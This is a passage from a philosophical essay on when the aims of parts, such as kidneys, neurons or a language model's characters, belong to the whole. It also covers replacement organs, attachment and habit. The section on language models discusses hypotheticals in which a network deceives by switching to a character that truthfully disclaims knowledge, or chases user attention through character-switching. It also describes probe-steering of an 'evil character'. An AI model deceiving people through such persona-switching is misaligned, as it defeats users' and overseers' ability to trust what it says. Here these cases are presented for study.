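Her desires must still depend somehow on what her parts do. If we explained her desire for salt by imagining a little man in her head who wants salt and works her arm, we would then have to explain why he wants it, perhaps with a smaller man inside his head. In the 1970s Dennett proposed stopping this regress by making the inner agents less intelligent than the person. One might only register tastes, another compare foods and another steer the arm. Each would be a team of still simpler agents, and so on, until the jobs, such as answering yes or no, were simple enough for a switch to do.

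The philosopher William Lycan developed this idea into a version of functionalism. He compared a person to a large organisation, with departments that contain smaller offices. On his view, whether something counts as a role or a realiser depends on the level at which we describe it. A kidney fills the role of regulating sodium, but being a kidney is also a role, which tubules and blood vessels fill together. Being a tubule is a role that cells fill.

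Dennett's regress stops only if the inner agents' aims are simpler than the person's. If the part that compares foods had its own desire for salt, and beliefs and plans about how to get it, we would have explained one desire with another just like it. So this account gives us no reason to attribute the parts' aims to the whole. In a company, a clerk may be trying to make two columns of figures match, while the company is trying to make a profit. The clerk may not care about profit, and the company could buy software that makes her task unnecessary.

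### What would make an aim hers?

For a part's aim to become the patient's, it would need to affect what she believes, plans and chooses. The philosopher Ned Block suggested a similar standard for one kind of consciousness, calling a state "access-conscious" if it is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, as the essayist Brian Tomasik explains on his website, Reducing Suffering. A desire needs much the same connections to the patient's beliefs and other desires.

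A full bladder produces a desire that meets this standard. As it stretches, a person feels an urge, and she can look for a toilet or decide to wait until the end of the film. A craving for salt also meets it, since she can satisfy the craving, resist it or mention it to her doctor. But she may still have no desire to keep her sodium level steady.

She could also come to want steady sodium, if her doctor explained what kidneys do and she began to plan her meals accordingly. She would then share her kidneys' aim, but because of what she had learned, not because the kidneys were hers. A nurse who had learned the same things could want steady sodium for her too.

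Some cases meet the standard only partly. Tomasik quotes a woman who had decided to have a smear test because she thought five minutes of pain every few years was worth it to avoid dying of cervical cancer. Another part of her, as she put it, wanted nobody to touch her and was probably incapable of doing the maths. That part made her scream during the test, but it had no role in her calculation. Still, it would be strange to deny that *she* wanted the test to stop, even though she also wanted to have it.

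A person doesn't have to approve of a desire for it to be hers, since smokers who wish they didn't crave cigarettes still crave them.

### Which level has the goal?

In *Machine wanting* (2013), Daniel McShea argues that all goal-directed systems have a nested structure, in which a larger field contains a smaller entity and guides it. The entity moves with some independence, so it can stray off course and return. For example, food is more concentrated near its source, and this difference brings a bacterium swimming towards the food back when it wanders. McShea thinks human wants probably work in a similar way, with a neural field of some kind guiding the mechanism that produces behaviour.

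A kidney tubule could also be goal-directed on this account, because hormones in the surrounding blood guide how much sodium its cells take up. The patient would then contain at least two nested structures, one in her kidneys and one in her brain. McShea's account doesn't imply that they share a goal, but it does suggest that we won't find the tubule's goal by studying the tubule alone. In a dish, its cells might keep taking up sodium, but without the body's hormones nothing would steer them towards the level the body needs.

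Kidney tubules also appear in another argument about levels. In 1945 the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser described newts with extra sets of chromosomes. Their cells were larger than usual, but the newts were about the normal size because they had fewer cells. In an ordinary newt, several cells form a ring around the hollow centre of a kidney tubule. In newts with larger cells, the tubule was still about the usual size, but fewer cells formed the ring. Where the cells were largest, one cell could bend to enclose the centre by itself.

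The biologist Michael Levin often uses Fankhauser's newts to argue that tissues have goals. Several cells form a ring by signalling to one another and fitting together, whereas a single giant cell has to bend its own internal skeleton. The newts are therefore a kind of substitution test, because the mechanism changed and the result stayed the same. Someone who assumed that the tissue was building a tubule of a certain size would have predicted this result correctly, but someone who knew only what each cell normally does would not.

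A stable result doesn't always show that something has a goal. A soap bubble is round whatever soap you use. Pressure from the surrounding tissue, for example, might account for some of the tubule's regularity. If someone disturbed a tubule while it was forming and it recovered its usual size, that would be better evidence of a goal. Even if the tissue does have this goal, the newt doesn't want tubules of any particular width, since it can't represent or choose a width.

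Levin's example suggests that a goal belongs to the smallest system that keeps producing the same result when its parts change. For the width of a tubule, that system may be the tubule itself, but for sodium balance it is much larger than the kidney, since rats without adrenal glands had to drink salty water to maintain their sodium balance. This balance is therefore a goal of the whole animal, in the sense that the animal's parts and behaviour together tend to bring it about. Yet the rats' choices suggested that they wanted the taste of sodium, so a goal can belong to a whole animal without being something the animal wants.

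This is probably the best way to defend Miller. The depressed student's body works to keep him alive, and that goal belongs to the whole body even if it doesn't belong to his kidneys. But that goal is not a second desire that we have to weigh against his desire to die. Anyone trying to help him has better reasons to offer, such as what his life could be like and what he would want if he recovered.

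### A kidney that thinks

In *Animalist functionalism* (2022), a post on his philosophy blog, Alexander Pruss imagines that too many X-rays have mutated one of his kidneys, so that it now performs the kinds of computation that would normally make someone conscious. The kidney can sense temperature and perhaps send out radio waves, but it hardly interacts with his brain. Pruss asks whether he would be conscious through his kidney. We can also ask whether any desires the kidney had would be his.

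The answer depends partly on what a person is. Pruss compares several views in another post on the same idea.

| What a person is | Whose thoughts would the kidney's be? |
|---|---|
| A brain | The kidney's, if anyone's, because the kidney isn't part of the person |
| A being whose mind is more than physical | Perhaps nobody's, because computation alone doesn't guarantee thought |
| An animal that thinks with any organ that computes in the right way | The person's, who now has two separate streams of thought |
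| An animal that thinks only with organs whose proper function is thinking | Nobody's, because thinking isn't a kidney's proper function |

Pruss has the intuition that he would not be conscious through the kidney, and that if there were two streams of consciousness, only one would be his. He takes this as evidence against combining functionalism with animalism, the view that people are animals. An animalist could avoid this objection by requiring proper function. But a commenter on Pruss's blog found it incredible that neurons could begin to think just because their activity had become "proper". And if proper function comes from evolutionary history, the patient's chance duplicate in the swamp couldn't think either.

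The intuition may instead depend on whether a desire has access to the person's beliefs, planning and choices. Pruss stipulates that the kidney and the brain barely interact. If nerves gradually grew between them, the kidney's conclusions would begin to occur to the man as he planned his day, and he could act on its desires or overrule them. At some point it would be natural to call those desires his. They seemed foreign because they were isolated from the rest of his mind, and the desires of an isolated region of his brain would seem foreign for the same reason. An animalist can agree that the isolated kidney is a separate thinker, but she then has to explain why the animal is one of the two thinkers and not the other.

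### Do the parts' aims matter morally?

If a kidney's aims are not the patient's, they might still matter for the kidney's own sake. The philosopher John Basl discusses a similar question about machines in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*. He calls something an *interest* if satisfying it contributes to an individual's welfare. A *psychological interest* requires the capacity for attitudes. A creature that felt the sensation we call pain, but could not mind it, would have no psychological interest in avoiding it. A *teleo interest* requires only that the individual's organisation serves goals. Many environmental ethicists have argued that organisms without feelings have teleo interests.

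Basl is willing to suppose that machines without consciousness have teleo interests too, but he argues that these make no difference to how we should treat the machines. If he is right, any teleo interests a kidney has presumably make no difference to how we should treat it either. Few people would say that a surgeon removing a diseased kidney must consider the kidney's welfare as well as the patient's.

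Tomasik is more sympathetic to small agents. He notes that people and simple computer programs all take in inputs, process them and produce outputs, and he sees only differences of degree between them. He also thinks that what is good for a whole can be bad for its parts. Suppose alcohol made the large network of nerves in the gut suffer. A person could then enjoy a drink that was hurting part of her. Tomasik hasn't decided how much such parts matter, and says he is not strongly moved by the fate of most present-day software.

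His examples also show how hard it is to say what a simple part wants. In some networks, each output cell "votes" for an action, and the network takes the action with the strongest vote. A losing cell has failed if its goal is to get its action chosen, but it may have succeeded if its goal is to report how good that action looks. Tomasik compares the cell to someone applying for a job. Her application alone doesn't show whether she wants to be chosen or just wants to give the hiring committee accurate information. If she also sends the committee cookies, that is good evidence that she wants the job. But the cell only votes, so its behaviour fits both goals equally well.

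Counting frustrated desires is difficult for the same reason. Suppose twenty programs write to the same part of a disk, one after another. If each wants its own pattern to stay there, nineteen desires are frustrated, but if each wants only some pattern to be there, no desires are frustrated.

Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, ask whether parts of a brain might be conscious without the person knowing. They wrote it for Rethink Priorities, an organisation that studies how to spend charitable money well. The argument for such subsystems has two premises. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated alone, and anything that would be conscious alone is still conscious inside a larger conscious system. A thought experiment of Block's makes the idea of minds within minds easier to picture. The people of China use two-way radios to reproduce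 the organisation of your brain for an hour. If functionalism is true, the system they form has a mind like yours, while each of them goes on having a mind too. (Block meant this as an objection to functionalism.)

The hypothesis could have large practical consequences. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. If there were one conscious subject for every 220 million neurons, a human brain would contain about 390. Someone who gave each premise a 20% chance would give both a 4% chance, and would otherwise expect one subject per brain. On average, she would expect a human brain to contain

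0.04 × 390 + 0.96 × 1 ≈ 17 subjects.

She might conclude that relieving a person's pain matters about 17 times as much as relieving a chicken's.

Fischer and colleagues recommend not acting on the hypothesis. If people have conscious subsystems, chickens probably do too, so the human advantage would probably be no more than about 400 to one. Yet they cite estimates that campaigns for chickens are at least 5,000 times better than the best health charities, if chickens' welfare counts as much as people's. The theories on which subsystems are likely to be conscious also imply that ants and mites are likely to be too, and there may be 20 quadrillion ants. Fischer and colleagues also think the premises are very improbable. Few groups of neurons, even those that do something very complicated, have states with the causes and effects that standard versions of functionalism require.

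This last reason also applies to desires. The brain cells that make salt attractive to a rat may do a complex job, but they have no beliefs about where the salt is and no plans for getting it.

### Networks, characters and agents

It is fairly clear what whole a kidney belongs to, but philosophers disagree about what the whole is in the case of language models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, discusses several things that might have a chatbot's desires, if anything does. These include the model itself (the trained network that every copy shares), a single copy running on particular hardware, and the "virtual instance" that carries on one conversation, whichever machines do the processing. Philosophers have tended to favour the virtual instance or something similar. Beckmann and Butlin argue that *personas*, the characters that a network can produce repeatedly,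 also have a role.

It is easier to say what has the desires when programmers have written them down. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss "language agents", which are programs built around a language model. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident keeps a file of observations and goals in English, and a language model uses the file to write the resident's plan for the day. One resident, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

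Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such a resident has desires according to most leading theories. Its efforts to arrange the party meet Stalnaker's standard, and its files roughly meet Lewis's, because its programmers designed them to work the way people ordinarily think beliefs and desires work. The resident would have no desires if desire required pleasure and the program couldn't feel any, and it might have none if desires had to work as they do in human brains.

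If this resident wants a party, the language model inside it doesn't have to want one. The same model writes plans for the other residents, who have different goals. If someone deleted the party from this resident's file, the resident would probably stop planning it, even though the model hadn't changed. So a whole can have a desire that even its most sophisticated part lacks.

An ordinary chatbot may have no such file. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) locates its goals in a character called the Assistant. In this account, a network first learns to imitate many characters, real and fictional, by predicting text. Further training then selects and refines one of them. We can discuss what the Assistant wants, as we can with a character in a novel, without assuming that the network wants anything.

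The authors, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains. At one extreme, the network could be like an alien creature (nicknamed a "shoggoth", after a monster in horror fiction) that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes at all. In between, it might contain a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. If a company trained such a system to keep users interested, it could learn to switch characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then pursue attention even though none of its characters wanted it.

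A network could deceive people without any of the characters it imitates lying. Suppose a company trains a network to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network can imitate Alice, who knows, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If it switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked.

Marks and colleagues report an experiment that shows how hard it is to separate the network's preferences from the character's. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. They found the same tendency across 50 versions, whereas the network before the further training usually gave both outcomes about equal chances.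 The Assistant's preferences had affected words that weren't the Assistant's. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the character's traits may simply affect other text the network writes. Against the shoggoth view, they observe that outside conversations the trained network usually continues text much as it did before the further training, with no sign of goals of its own.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the characters themselves have minds, in response to Jonathan Birch, who thinks a persisting character is an illusion. One reply in a conversation may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Texas, with only the transcript connecting them. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, so its mind can continue when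 the hardware changes.

They compare chatbots with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Other players can predict what the queen will do from her desires, but they can do at least as well by considering that Roberta wants an enjoyable game and knows how the queen should behave. Thinking about Roberta also helps when she steps out of character, so there is no need to suppose that the queen has a mind. A chatbot's character is different, they argue, because the network behind it has no coherent psychology, so the character's desires best explain what the chatbot says. The character also differs from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree on what Wilson wants, but two users can test their predictions against what a chatbot says.

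Keeling and Street's argument depends on Dennett's view that something has mental states if attributing them is the best way to predict what it does, which they don't try to prove. It also depends on nobody playing Roberta's part. They cite Marks and colleagues' observations about text outside conversations, but the coin experiment makes those observations less decisive. If the network has preferences that affect whatever it writes, it may be a little more like Roberta than they suppose.

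Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside the network. They used two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and drew on 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, ordinary requests and harmful ones. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks and recorded which it chose to do. From these choices they calculated a score for each task, so that tasks with higher scores were the ones the model tended to choose. They then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts the score from the network's internal activity after it reads the task:

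predicted score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is a list of numbers describing that activity, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. On tasks not used in its training, the probe's predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect match. A similar probe that used only a separate program's summary of the text did worse.

Gilg and colleagues then told Gemma to play an evil character. They paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics. The probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average when Gemma was the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. The probe based on the text alone still scored them lower. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the Assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That correlation is weak, but it should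 have been negative if the probe detected only what the Assistant likes.

The researchers could also change Gemma's choices with the probe's weights, *w*. By adding a multiple of *w* to the activity for one task and subtracting it from the activity for the other, they could move the chance that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%. For six other characters, the same weights moved the average from about 5% to about 95%. Pushing in a random direction had no effect. In open-ended conversation, adding *w* seemed to make the evil character more evil but did not make the Assistant measurably evil.

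The characters that Gemma plays therefore seem to share some machinery for preferring things, but not the preferences themselves. Two cooks can similarly use the same kitchen scales, one to choose the heavier melon and the other to choose the lighter one. This part of the network contributes to each character's choices, but has no fixed aim that it passes on to them all. If the network had aims of its own, some preference ought to remain whichever character it was playing. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one, though they tested only a few characters and don't claim to have found every part of the network that affects its preferences.

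Their results for Qwen were less clear. The probe predicted Qwen's choices well, but the researchers could not use it to control those choices as they had with Gemma. They also compared the ordinary Assistant with a version of Qwen that had become a sadist through further training, not just through instructions. A probe for either character predicted almost nothing about the other's preferences. Training may give a character its own mechanism for preferences, or a larger network may have room to keep its characters more separate.

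## When is a means wanted for itself?

A patient can care about her kidneys whether or not she cares about their function. Most people value their kidneys as a means to staying alive and well. But a patient might also care about the kidneys themselves, and then she would lose something she wanted even if a device replaced them and did all their work.

### Parfit's artificial eyes

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that this sort of loss should hardly matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines artificial eyes for people who have gone blind. A lens lets in light, and a small computer sends signals along the optic nerve like those of a natural eye. The wearer has the same visual experiences as before, and they depend reliably on what is in front of her. Some might say that she isn't really *seeing*, because seeing requires the normal cause. Parfit replies that what she has is just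 as good, both for finding out what is there and for the pleasure of looking at it.

His reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. A person values her eyes for the experiences and knowledge they give her.
2. Artificial eyes could give her the same experiences and knowledge.
3. The only difference left is that the cause is abnormal, which is trivial.
4. So she has no good reason to turn them down.

Parfit mentions one drawback, that other people might find the eyes disturbing to look at. But that is another effect, and better-looking eyes would remove it. "It is the effect which matters," he writes, and he takes the same view of transplants. If the new organ works just as well, he thinks it can't matter that it is new.

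This claim is about what it is rational to care about, and Parfit knows that people's feelings may not follow it. He also makes an exception for mild preferences. We understand why someone would want to keep her wedding ring rather than take an exact copy, and he thinks it may not be irrational to care a little about keeping one's own body in the same way, though it would be irrational to care a great deal.

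Someone who prefers natural eyes could reject step 1, because people sometimes want a thing partly for its cause. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious just after a companion shouts to him. The companion later tells the climber what he shouted, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. Parfit agrees that this isn't a real memory, since it came from the companion's report. If the climber wanted to remember the shout, even an accurate apparent memory doesn't give him what he wanted. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the general point against Parfit that causes can matter too.

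Step 3 is also open to doubt, because Parfit says little to persuade someone who thinks the abnormal cause matters. Adams (1989) made a similar complaint about a different part of the book, in which Parfit attacks the theory that rational people pursue their own interests. Adams didn't see why supporters of that theory needed an argument for giving one relation more importance than another, when Parfit gives no argument that pain matters rationally in a way that the smell of eucalyptus doesn't. A patient who cares about having natural organs could also reply that this concern needs no argument. Parfit's argument works against someone who wants only the effect and still insists on the usual cause, but it can't show that the effect is all anyone should want.

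### What dialysis leaves undone

Patients with kidney failure don't face Parfit's choice, because no existing device does everything a kidney does. Dialysis, the usual treatment, removes waste and excess water from the blood through a thin membrane. Hechanova (2026), in *Overview of Kidney Replacement Therapy*, explains that dialysis also balances the salts in the blood but doesn't correct the shortage of two hormones that healthy kidneys supply. One is erythropoietin, which stimulates the body to make red blood cells, and the other is the active form of vitamin D.

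| What healthy kidneys do | Does dialysis do it? |
|---|---|
| Remove small waste molecules, such as urea | yes |
| Balance sodium, potassium and other salts | yes |
| Remove excess water | yes |
| Clear wastes that bind to proteins in the blood | only partly |
| Make erythropoietin | no |
| Activate vitamin D | no |

Kidneys clear the protein-bound wastes mainly through living cells in the tubules that pump them out, according to *Strategies for Removal of Protein-Bound Uremic Toxins in Hemodialysis*, whereas dialysis replaces only the kidney's filters. Drugs can make up for some of what dialysis doesn't do. For example, doctors give calcitriol, a form of active vitamin D, and other drugs that help control phosphate, according to MSD Manuals' *Medical Aspects of Long-Term Kidney Replacement Therapy*.

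A kidney fills many functional roles, and an engineer who wants to replace it has to decide which to include. UCLA Health describes a wearable artificial kidney with separate modules for several jobs. One keeps cells and proteins in the blood, another keeps sugar out of the artificial urine, others move salts, and another adjusts the water. The imaginary device in Offer A, which regulates only sodium, would leave a real patient very ill.

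Other engineers have added living kidney cells to a filter. In a trial of 58 patients whose kidneys had suddenly failed, 33% of those treated with such a device died within 28 days, compared with 61% of those given the usual treatment. With so few patients, this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.08). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Research Progress and Critical Challenges of Bioartificial Kidneys in Renal Replacement Therapy*, report that researchers stopped a later trial early because it was unlikely to show the benefit they were looking for. Patients in the comparison group, whose device contained no cells, had done unexpectedly well. The device seems to have calmed inflammation even without cells, so the researchers had misjudged how much of the benefit came from the cells. Implantable versions with living cells are still being tested in animals. In one test, about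 90% of the human kidney cells were still alive after a week inside pigs.

Patients can prefer a transplant to dialysis without caring about kidneys for their own sake. *Chronic Kidney Disease Education Class Improves Rates of Early Access Creation* reports that 48 of 62 patients most wanted a transplant before they needed dialysis, while 14 preferred some form of dialysis. Someone could prefer a transplant because a living kidney does more than a machine and people with transplants live longer. Chen and colleagues put five-year survival on dialysis at about 42% in the United States and 33% in China. Dialysis also interrupts work, school and leisure, and Hechanova notes that patients can feel angry or guilty about depending on it. The transplanted kidney also comes from someone else, so these rankings can't show that anyone is attached to the organs she was born with.

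Researchers can separate such reasons with a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people choose repeatedly between treatments whose benefits and harms vary. *Patient Preferences for Longer or More Frequent In-Center Hemodialysis Regimens* describes one in which British patients chose between dialysis schedules with different effects on survival, hospital stays, quality of life and complications. The researchers could use these choices to estimate how much of one benefit a patient would give up for another. They could put the offer based on Rowland's design to real patients by adding two options, a living kidney and a device with the same effects.

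Surveys about pig kidneys come closer to this test, because they ask people to imagine a different organ with the same effects. A review of 14 studies, *Attitudes of patients with renal disease on xenotransplantation*, found that 63% of kidney patients would accept an animal kidney that worked as well as a human one, but only 15% would accept one that worked less well, so results mattered a great deal to them. In another survey, *Attitudes to Clinical Pig Kidney Xenotransplantation among Medical Providers and Patients*, 113 of 163 patients were willing to accept a pig kidney if the risks and results were similar to those of a human one. *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation* reports that the two people who have lived longest with pig kidneys emphasised renewed hope and a better quality of life, much as people with human transplants do.

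Patients who would refuse a pig kidney may not be attached to human ones. Patients in the review worried about infection, social stigma and animal rights. In *Developing European policy on xenotransplantation*, Al-Haboubi, Boadu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,193 people in the UK and found that 59% would accept an organ from a pig. Those who wanted to ban such transplants mostly objected to genetically modifying pigs or keeping them in sterile conditions indoors. A patient who would accept a pig kidney may also still prefer a human one, if her alternative is to wait for years and perhaps die.

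### Cohen's case for keeping things

Even if nobody has yet shown that patients are attached to their kidneys, they might have good reason to be. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen believed that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

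1. Some existing things are valuable in themselves.
2. To value such a thing properly is to value that particular thing, not just the amount of value it contains.
3. If you value a particular thing, you have some reason to keep it, and the offer of something better doesn't cancel that reason.
4. So you have some reason to keep valuable things, even if the result is a little less value overall.

A dealer who cared only about the amount of value in his gallery would swap any painting for a slightly better one. Cohen thinks he would be missing something about the paintings. But the bias toward keeping existing valuable things isn't absolute, as *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes clear, so a large enough improvement could justify the swap.

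Cohen also describes valuing something because of its special relation to oneself. He had owned the same pencil eraser for decades, and would have hated to lose it even if offered another with the same worn shape and dingy colour. Nobody else had any reason to want that eraser. He also suggests that we should accept some things as given rather than trying to improve everything. Someone could accept her body in this way rather than see it as equipment to upgrade.

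The numbered argument may not cover kidneys. Step 1 applies only to things that are valuable in themselves, and a kidney may be valuable only for what it does. Some people admire kidneys for more than their usefulness. Ira Kurtz, who leads the work on the wearable device at UCLA, considers the kidney the most fascinating organ in the body. But the patient's attachment is more likely to resemble Cohen's feeling for his eraser. She may see nothing special about kidneys in general and still want to keep these two, because they have been part of her all her life.

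The most serious reply to Cohen is that the existing thing may be more valuable than he allows. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that an object's value can depend on facts outside it, such as its historical significance. A new cathedral might be more beautiful than an old one but lack its eight hundred years of worship. If we count that history as part of the old cathedral's value, keeping the building may not sacrifice any value, and we can explain many of Cohen's examples without a special reason to conserve. To answer this, Cohen needs a case in which the replacement is better even counting the history but refusing it still seems right, and people's intuitions about such cases are much less clear.

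Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to keep things on psychology. People become attached to things in their lives, including things of no great value, and breaking an attachment hurts. Suppose, then, that the surgeon offers the patient both the device and a pill that prevents any feeling of loss. If she wanted only to avoid the pain of parting, she should now accept. If she still refuses, she wants to keep the kidneys themselves, although Quigley could say that her attachment gave her that desire.

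*Warrants to conserve* (2021) argues instead that only one type of value calls for conservation, and that some of a thing's ordinary properties can directly justify keeping it. On that view, the fact that something already exists is not by itself a reason to keep it, so the justification isn't just status quo bias. To apply this to kidneys, we would have to say which of their properties justify keeping them. A replacement with the same properties would presumably deserve the same care once it was in place.

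### Natural products and copied toys

Psychologists have used food, medicine and toys to test more directly how often people want a particular thing rather than what it does, which none of these arguments establishes.

Rozin (2005), in *The Meaning of “Natural”*, asked American students and adults waiting for jury service in Philadelphia to rate how natural various things were, before and after changes such as freezing, mixing or genetic engineering. Chemical changes reduced the ratings much more than physical ones. How a thing had been processed generally mattered more than its final contents. Later research on genetically modified foods in two cultures found that content mattered at least as much as processing, so which matters more may depend on the food and on how researchers ask.

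Paul Rozin and colleagues had asked about preferences, rather than ratings of naturalness, in a separate study in 2004. People chose between natural and artificial versions of foods and medicines, and many chose the natural version and gave health as their reason. The researchers then told them to suppose that the two versions were equally healthy or, for medicines, equally effective. The great majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did, and most of them continued to prefer it even when the two were chemically identical.

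If they accepted those terms, they wanted something other than any effect the product would have on them. Some may not have accepted the terms, just as some people turn down the experience machine because it might break. The preference was also weaker for medicines than for foods, and an artificial kidney is more like a medicine. Since the natural version cost nothing extra, the study didn't show how strongly they wanted it.

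A preference for natural things is also different from an attachment to one thing. Someone who cares about naturalness might be just as happy with a stranger's kidney as with her own. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, looked for attachment to individual objects by showing young children a machine that appeared to copy anything they put in it. In fact, an assistant behind a screen slipped in a matching object. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as the blanket or soft toy they slept with, than a copy of an ordinary favourite toy. A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their special object, and most of the others wanted the original back, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*.

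In the second experiment, slightly older children, aged about six and a half, saw the machine copy cups and spoons. They often valued the original more than the copy when told that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II, but valued the two equally when told only that it was made of silver. Doubts about the machine don't easily explain this difference, because they should have lowered the value of both copies. The children seem to have thought that the machine could reproduce silver but not a connection with the Queen.

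The experiment with the special objects has a weakness, because a child may think a copy lacks something important. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom used a similar machine to "copy" a live hamster. Five- and six-year-olds thought the second hamster had more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. Nathalia Gjersoe and colleagues later found that children attribute more mental life to toys they are attached to. If a child thinks her bear remembers her and the machine doesn't copy memories, she could refuse the copy because it wouldn't know her. She would be like the patient who turns down Offer A because the device does less than her kidneys.

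Adults value originals too, but how much they do can vary by culture. Gjersoe and colleagues reported in 2014 that Americans placed more value than Indians did on original objects connected with a particular person, such as a sweater or a work of art. The two groups placed about the same value on originals without that connection, such as a moon rock. So attachment to particular objects may depend partly on how a culture thinks about the people who owned or made them.

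### How money becomes an end

A blanket probably comforts a child before the child becomes attached to it. John Stuart Mill described the same change in adults' feelings about money in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Money is at first no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, he argued, because it is worth only what it can buy. Yet some people come to want to have money more than to spend it, and this desire can grow while their desires for the things it could buy fade.

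Mill needed to explain this because he held that happiness is the only thing people ultimately want. He argued that we associate money so closely with the pleasures it brings that having it becomes pleasant too. Money then becomes part of the miser's happiness rather than a means to it. In the terms introduced for the civil person who holds back from yelling, the miser has something like a realizer desire, because having money is part of what his happiness consists in.

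A miser could have other motives, though. He may want security in case he falls ill, or the feeling that he could buy anything he liked. Suppose the government abolishes his currency and nobody will ever accept it again. If he loses interest in his coins, he wanted purchasing power, even though he never meant to use it. If he goes on counting them just as happily, he wants the coins themselves.

The psychologist Gordon Allport turned Mill's observation into a general theory of adult motivation. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argues that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it, which is what Allport means by "functional autonomy". A sailor may first go to sea to earn a living, and still long for the sea years later, when he is a rich banker who doesn't need the wage. Similarly, a craftsman still takes care over his work when his income and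 reputation no longer depend on it. Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced all adult desires to a few basic drives. He thought that knowing how a desire began doesn't tell us what it is now a desire for.

He also cited studies of rats. Rats that had learned a task when hungry often still performed it when full. Experimenters irritated other rats' ears with a chemical, and those rats kept scratching more than usual after the skin seemed to have healed.

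Critics doubted that these motives were independent. The banker might miss the company, the fresh air or his youth, in which case going to sea would still be a means to something he wants. David McClelland argued in 1942 that some apparent cases of functional autonomy could be *extinction*, the gradual fading of a learned response when its reward stops. Extinction can take a long time, so an observer might mistake a fading habit for a permanent motive. Critics also complained that Allport had named the change without explaining it. Most people who take a bus to work for twenty years never come to love it, and he needed to explain why the sailor was different.

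Allport eventually divided his cases into repetitive behaviour that keeps going, such as the rats' scratching, and interests and values that have become part of who someone is. This helps with the first criticism, because he no longer treats the scratching rat and the homesick sailor as examples of the same thing, but it still doesn't explain why sailors come to love the sea.

### Rats that work for food they don't want

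In the early 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams used a better test of what keeps a trained animal working, called *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then let it eat the same pellets and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. They repeat this until the rat will no longer eat the pellets. Finally, they return it to the lever but deliver no pellets, so it has to rely on what it already knows.

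A rat that presses a lever to get pellets should press less once the pellets disgust it, and after moderate training rats do. In an experiment Adams published in 1982, rats that had earned pellets with 100 presses pressed less, but rats that had earned them with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food.

Psychologists call the second group's pressing a *habit*, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers it without any thought of the pellets. The result doesn't show that these rats had come to want to press, as the miser came to want money. A rat that wanted to press the lever would use its other knowledge to do so, for example by learning a new route to reach it. A habit produces only the usual movement in the usual situation. Someone who moves house and absent-mindedly drives to her old address doesn't want to be there, and is annoyed when she notices where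 she is.

The rats' behavior when the pellets returned supports this interpretation. Once pressing again produced the food that had made them ill, they soon pressed less. If they had wanted pressing for its own sake, they could have kept pressing and left the pellets uneaten. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a food that has made a rat ill might put it off pressing even if it enjoyed pressing.

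Practice doesn't always produce habits, either. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to perform two actions for two different foods, and even after long training, what the rats did still depended on how much they wanted each food at the time. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits in people through extra practice. So the experiments on habits show that animals *can* keep using a means after they stop wanting the end, but not that they usually do.

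The kidney patient could develop a habit like this. Suppose she measures every glass of water while on dialysis and keeps measuring after a successful transplant. If she stops as soon as someone points it out, it was only a habit. If she still wants to keep the measuring jug, and would replace it if it broke, she may have come to want the routine for itself.

### Wanting the sign

In *sign-tracking*, an animal is drawn to the signal for a reward, sometimes more than to the place where the reward will arrive. The usual experiment is like the salt-lever one, but the lever signals a food pellet, which drops into a tray. Some rats, called *goal-trackers*, go to the tray and wait, while others, called *sign-trackers*, go to the lever and sniff, grasp and bite it.

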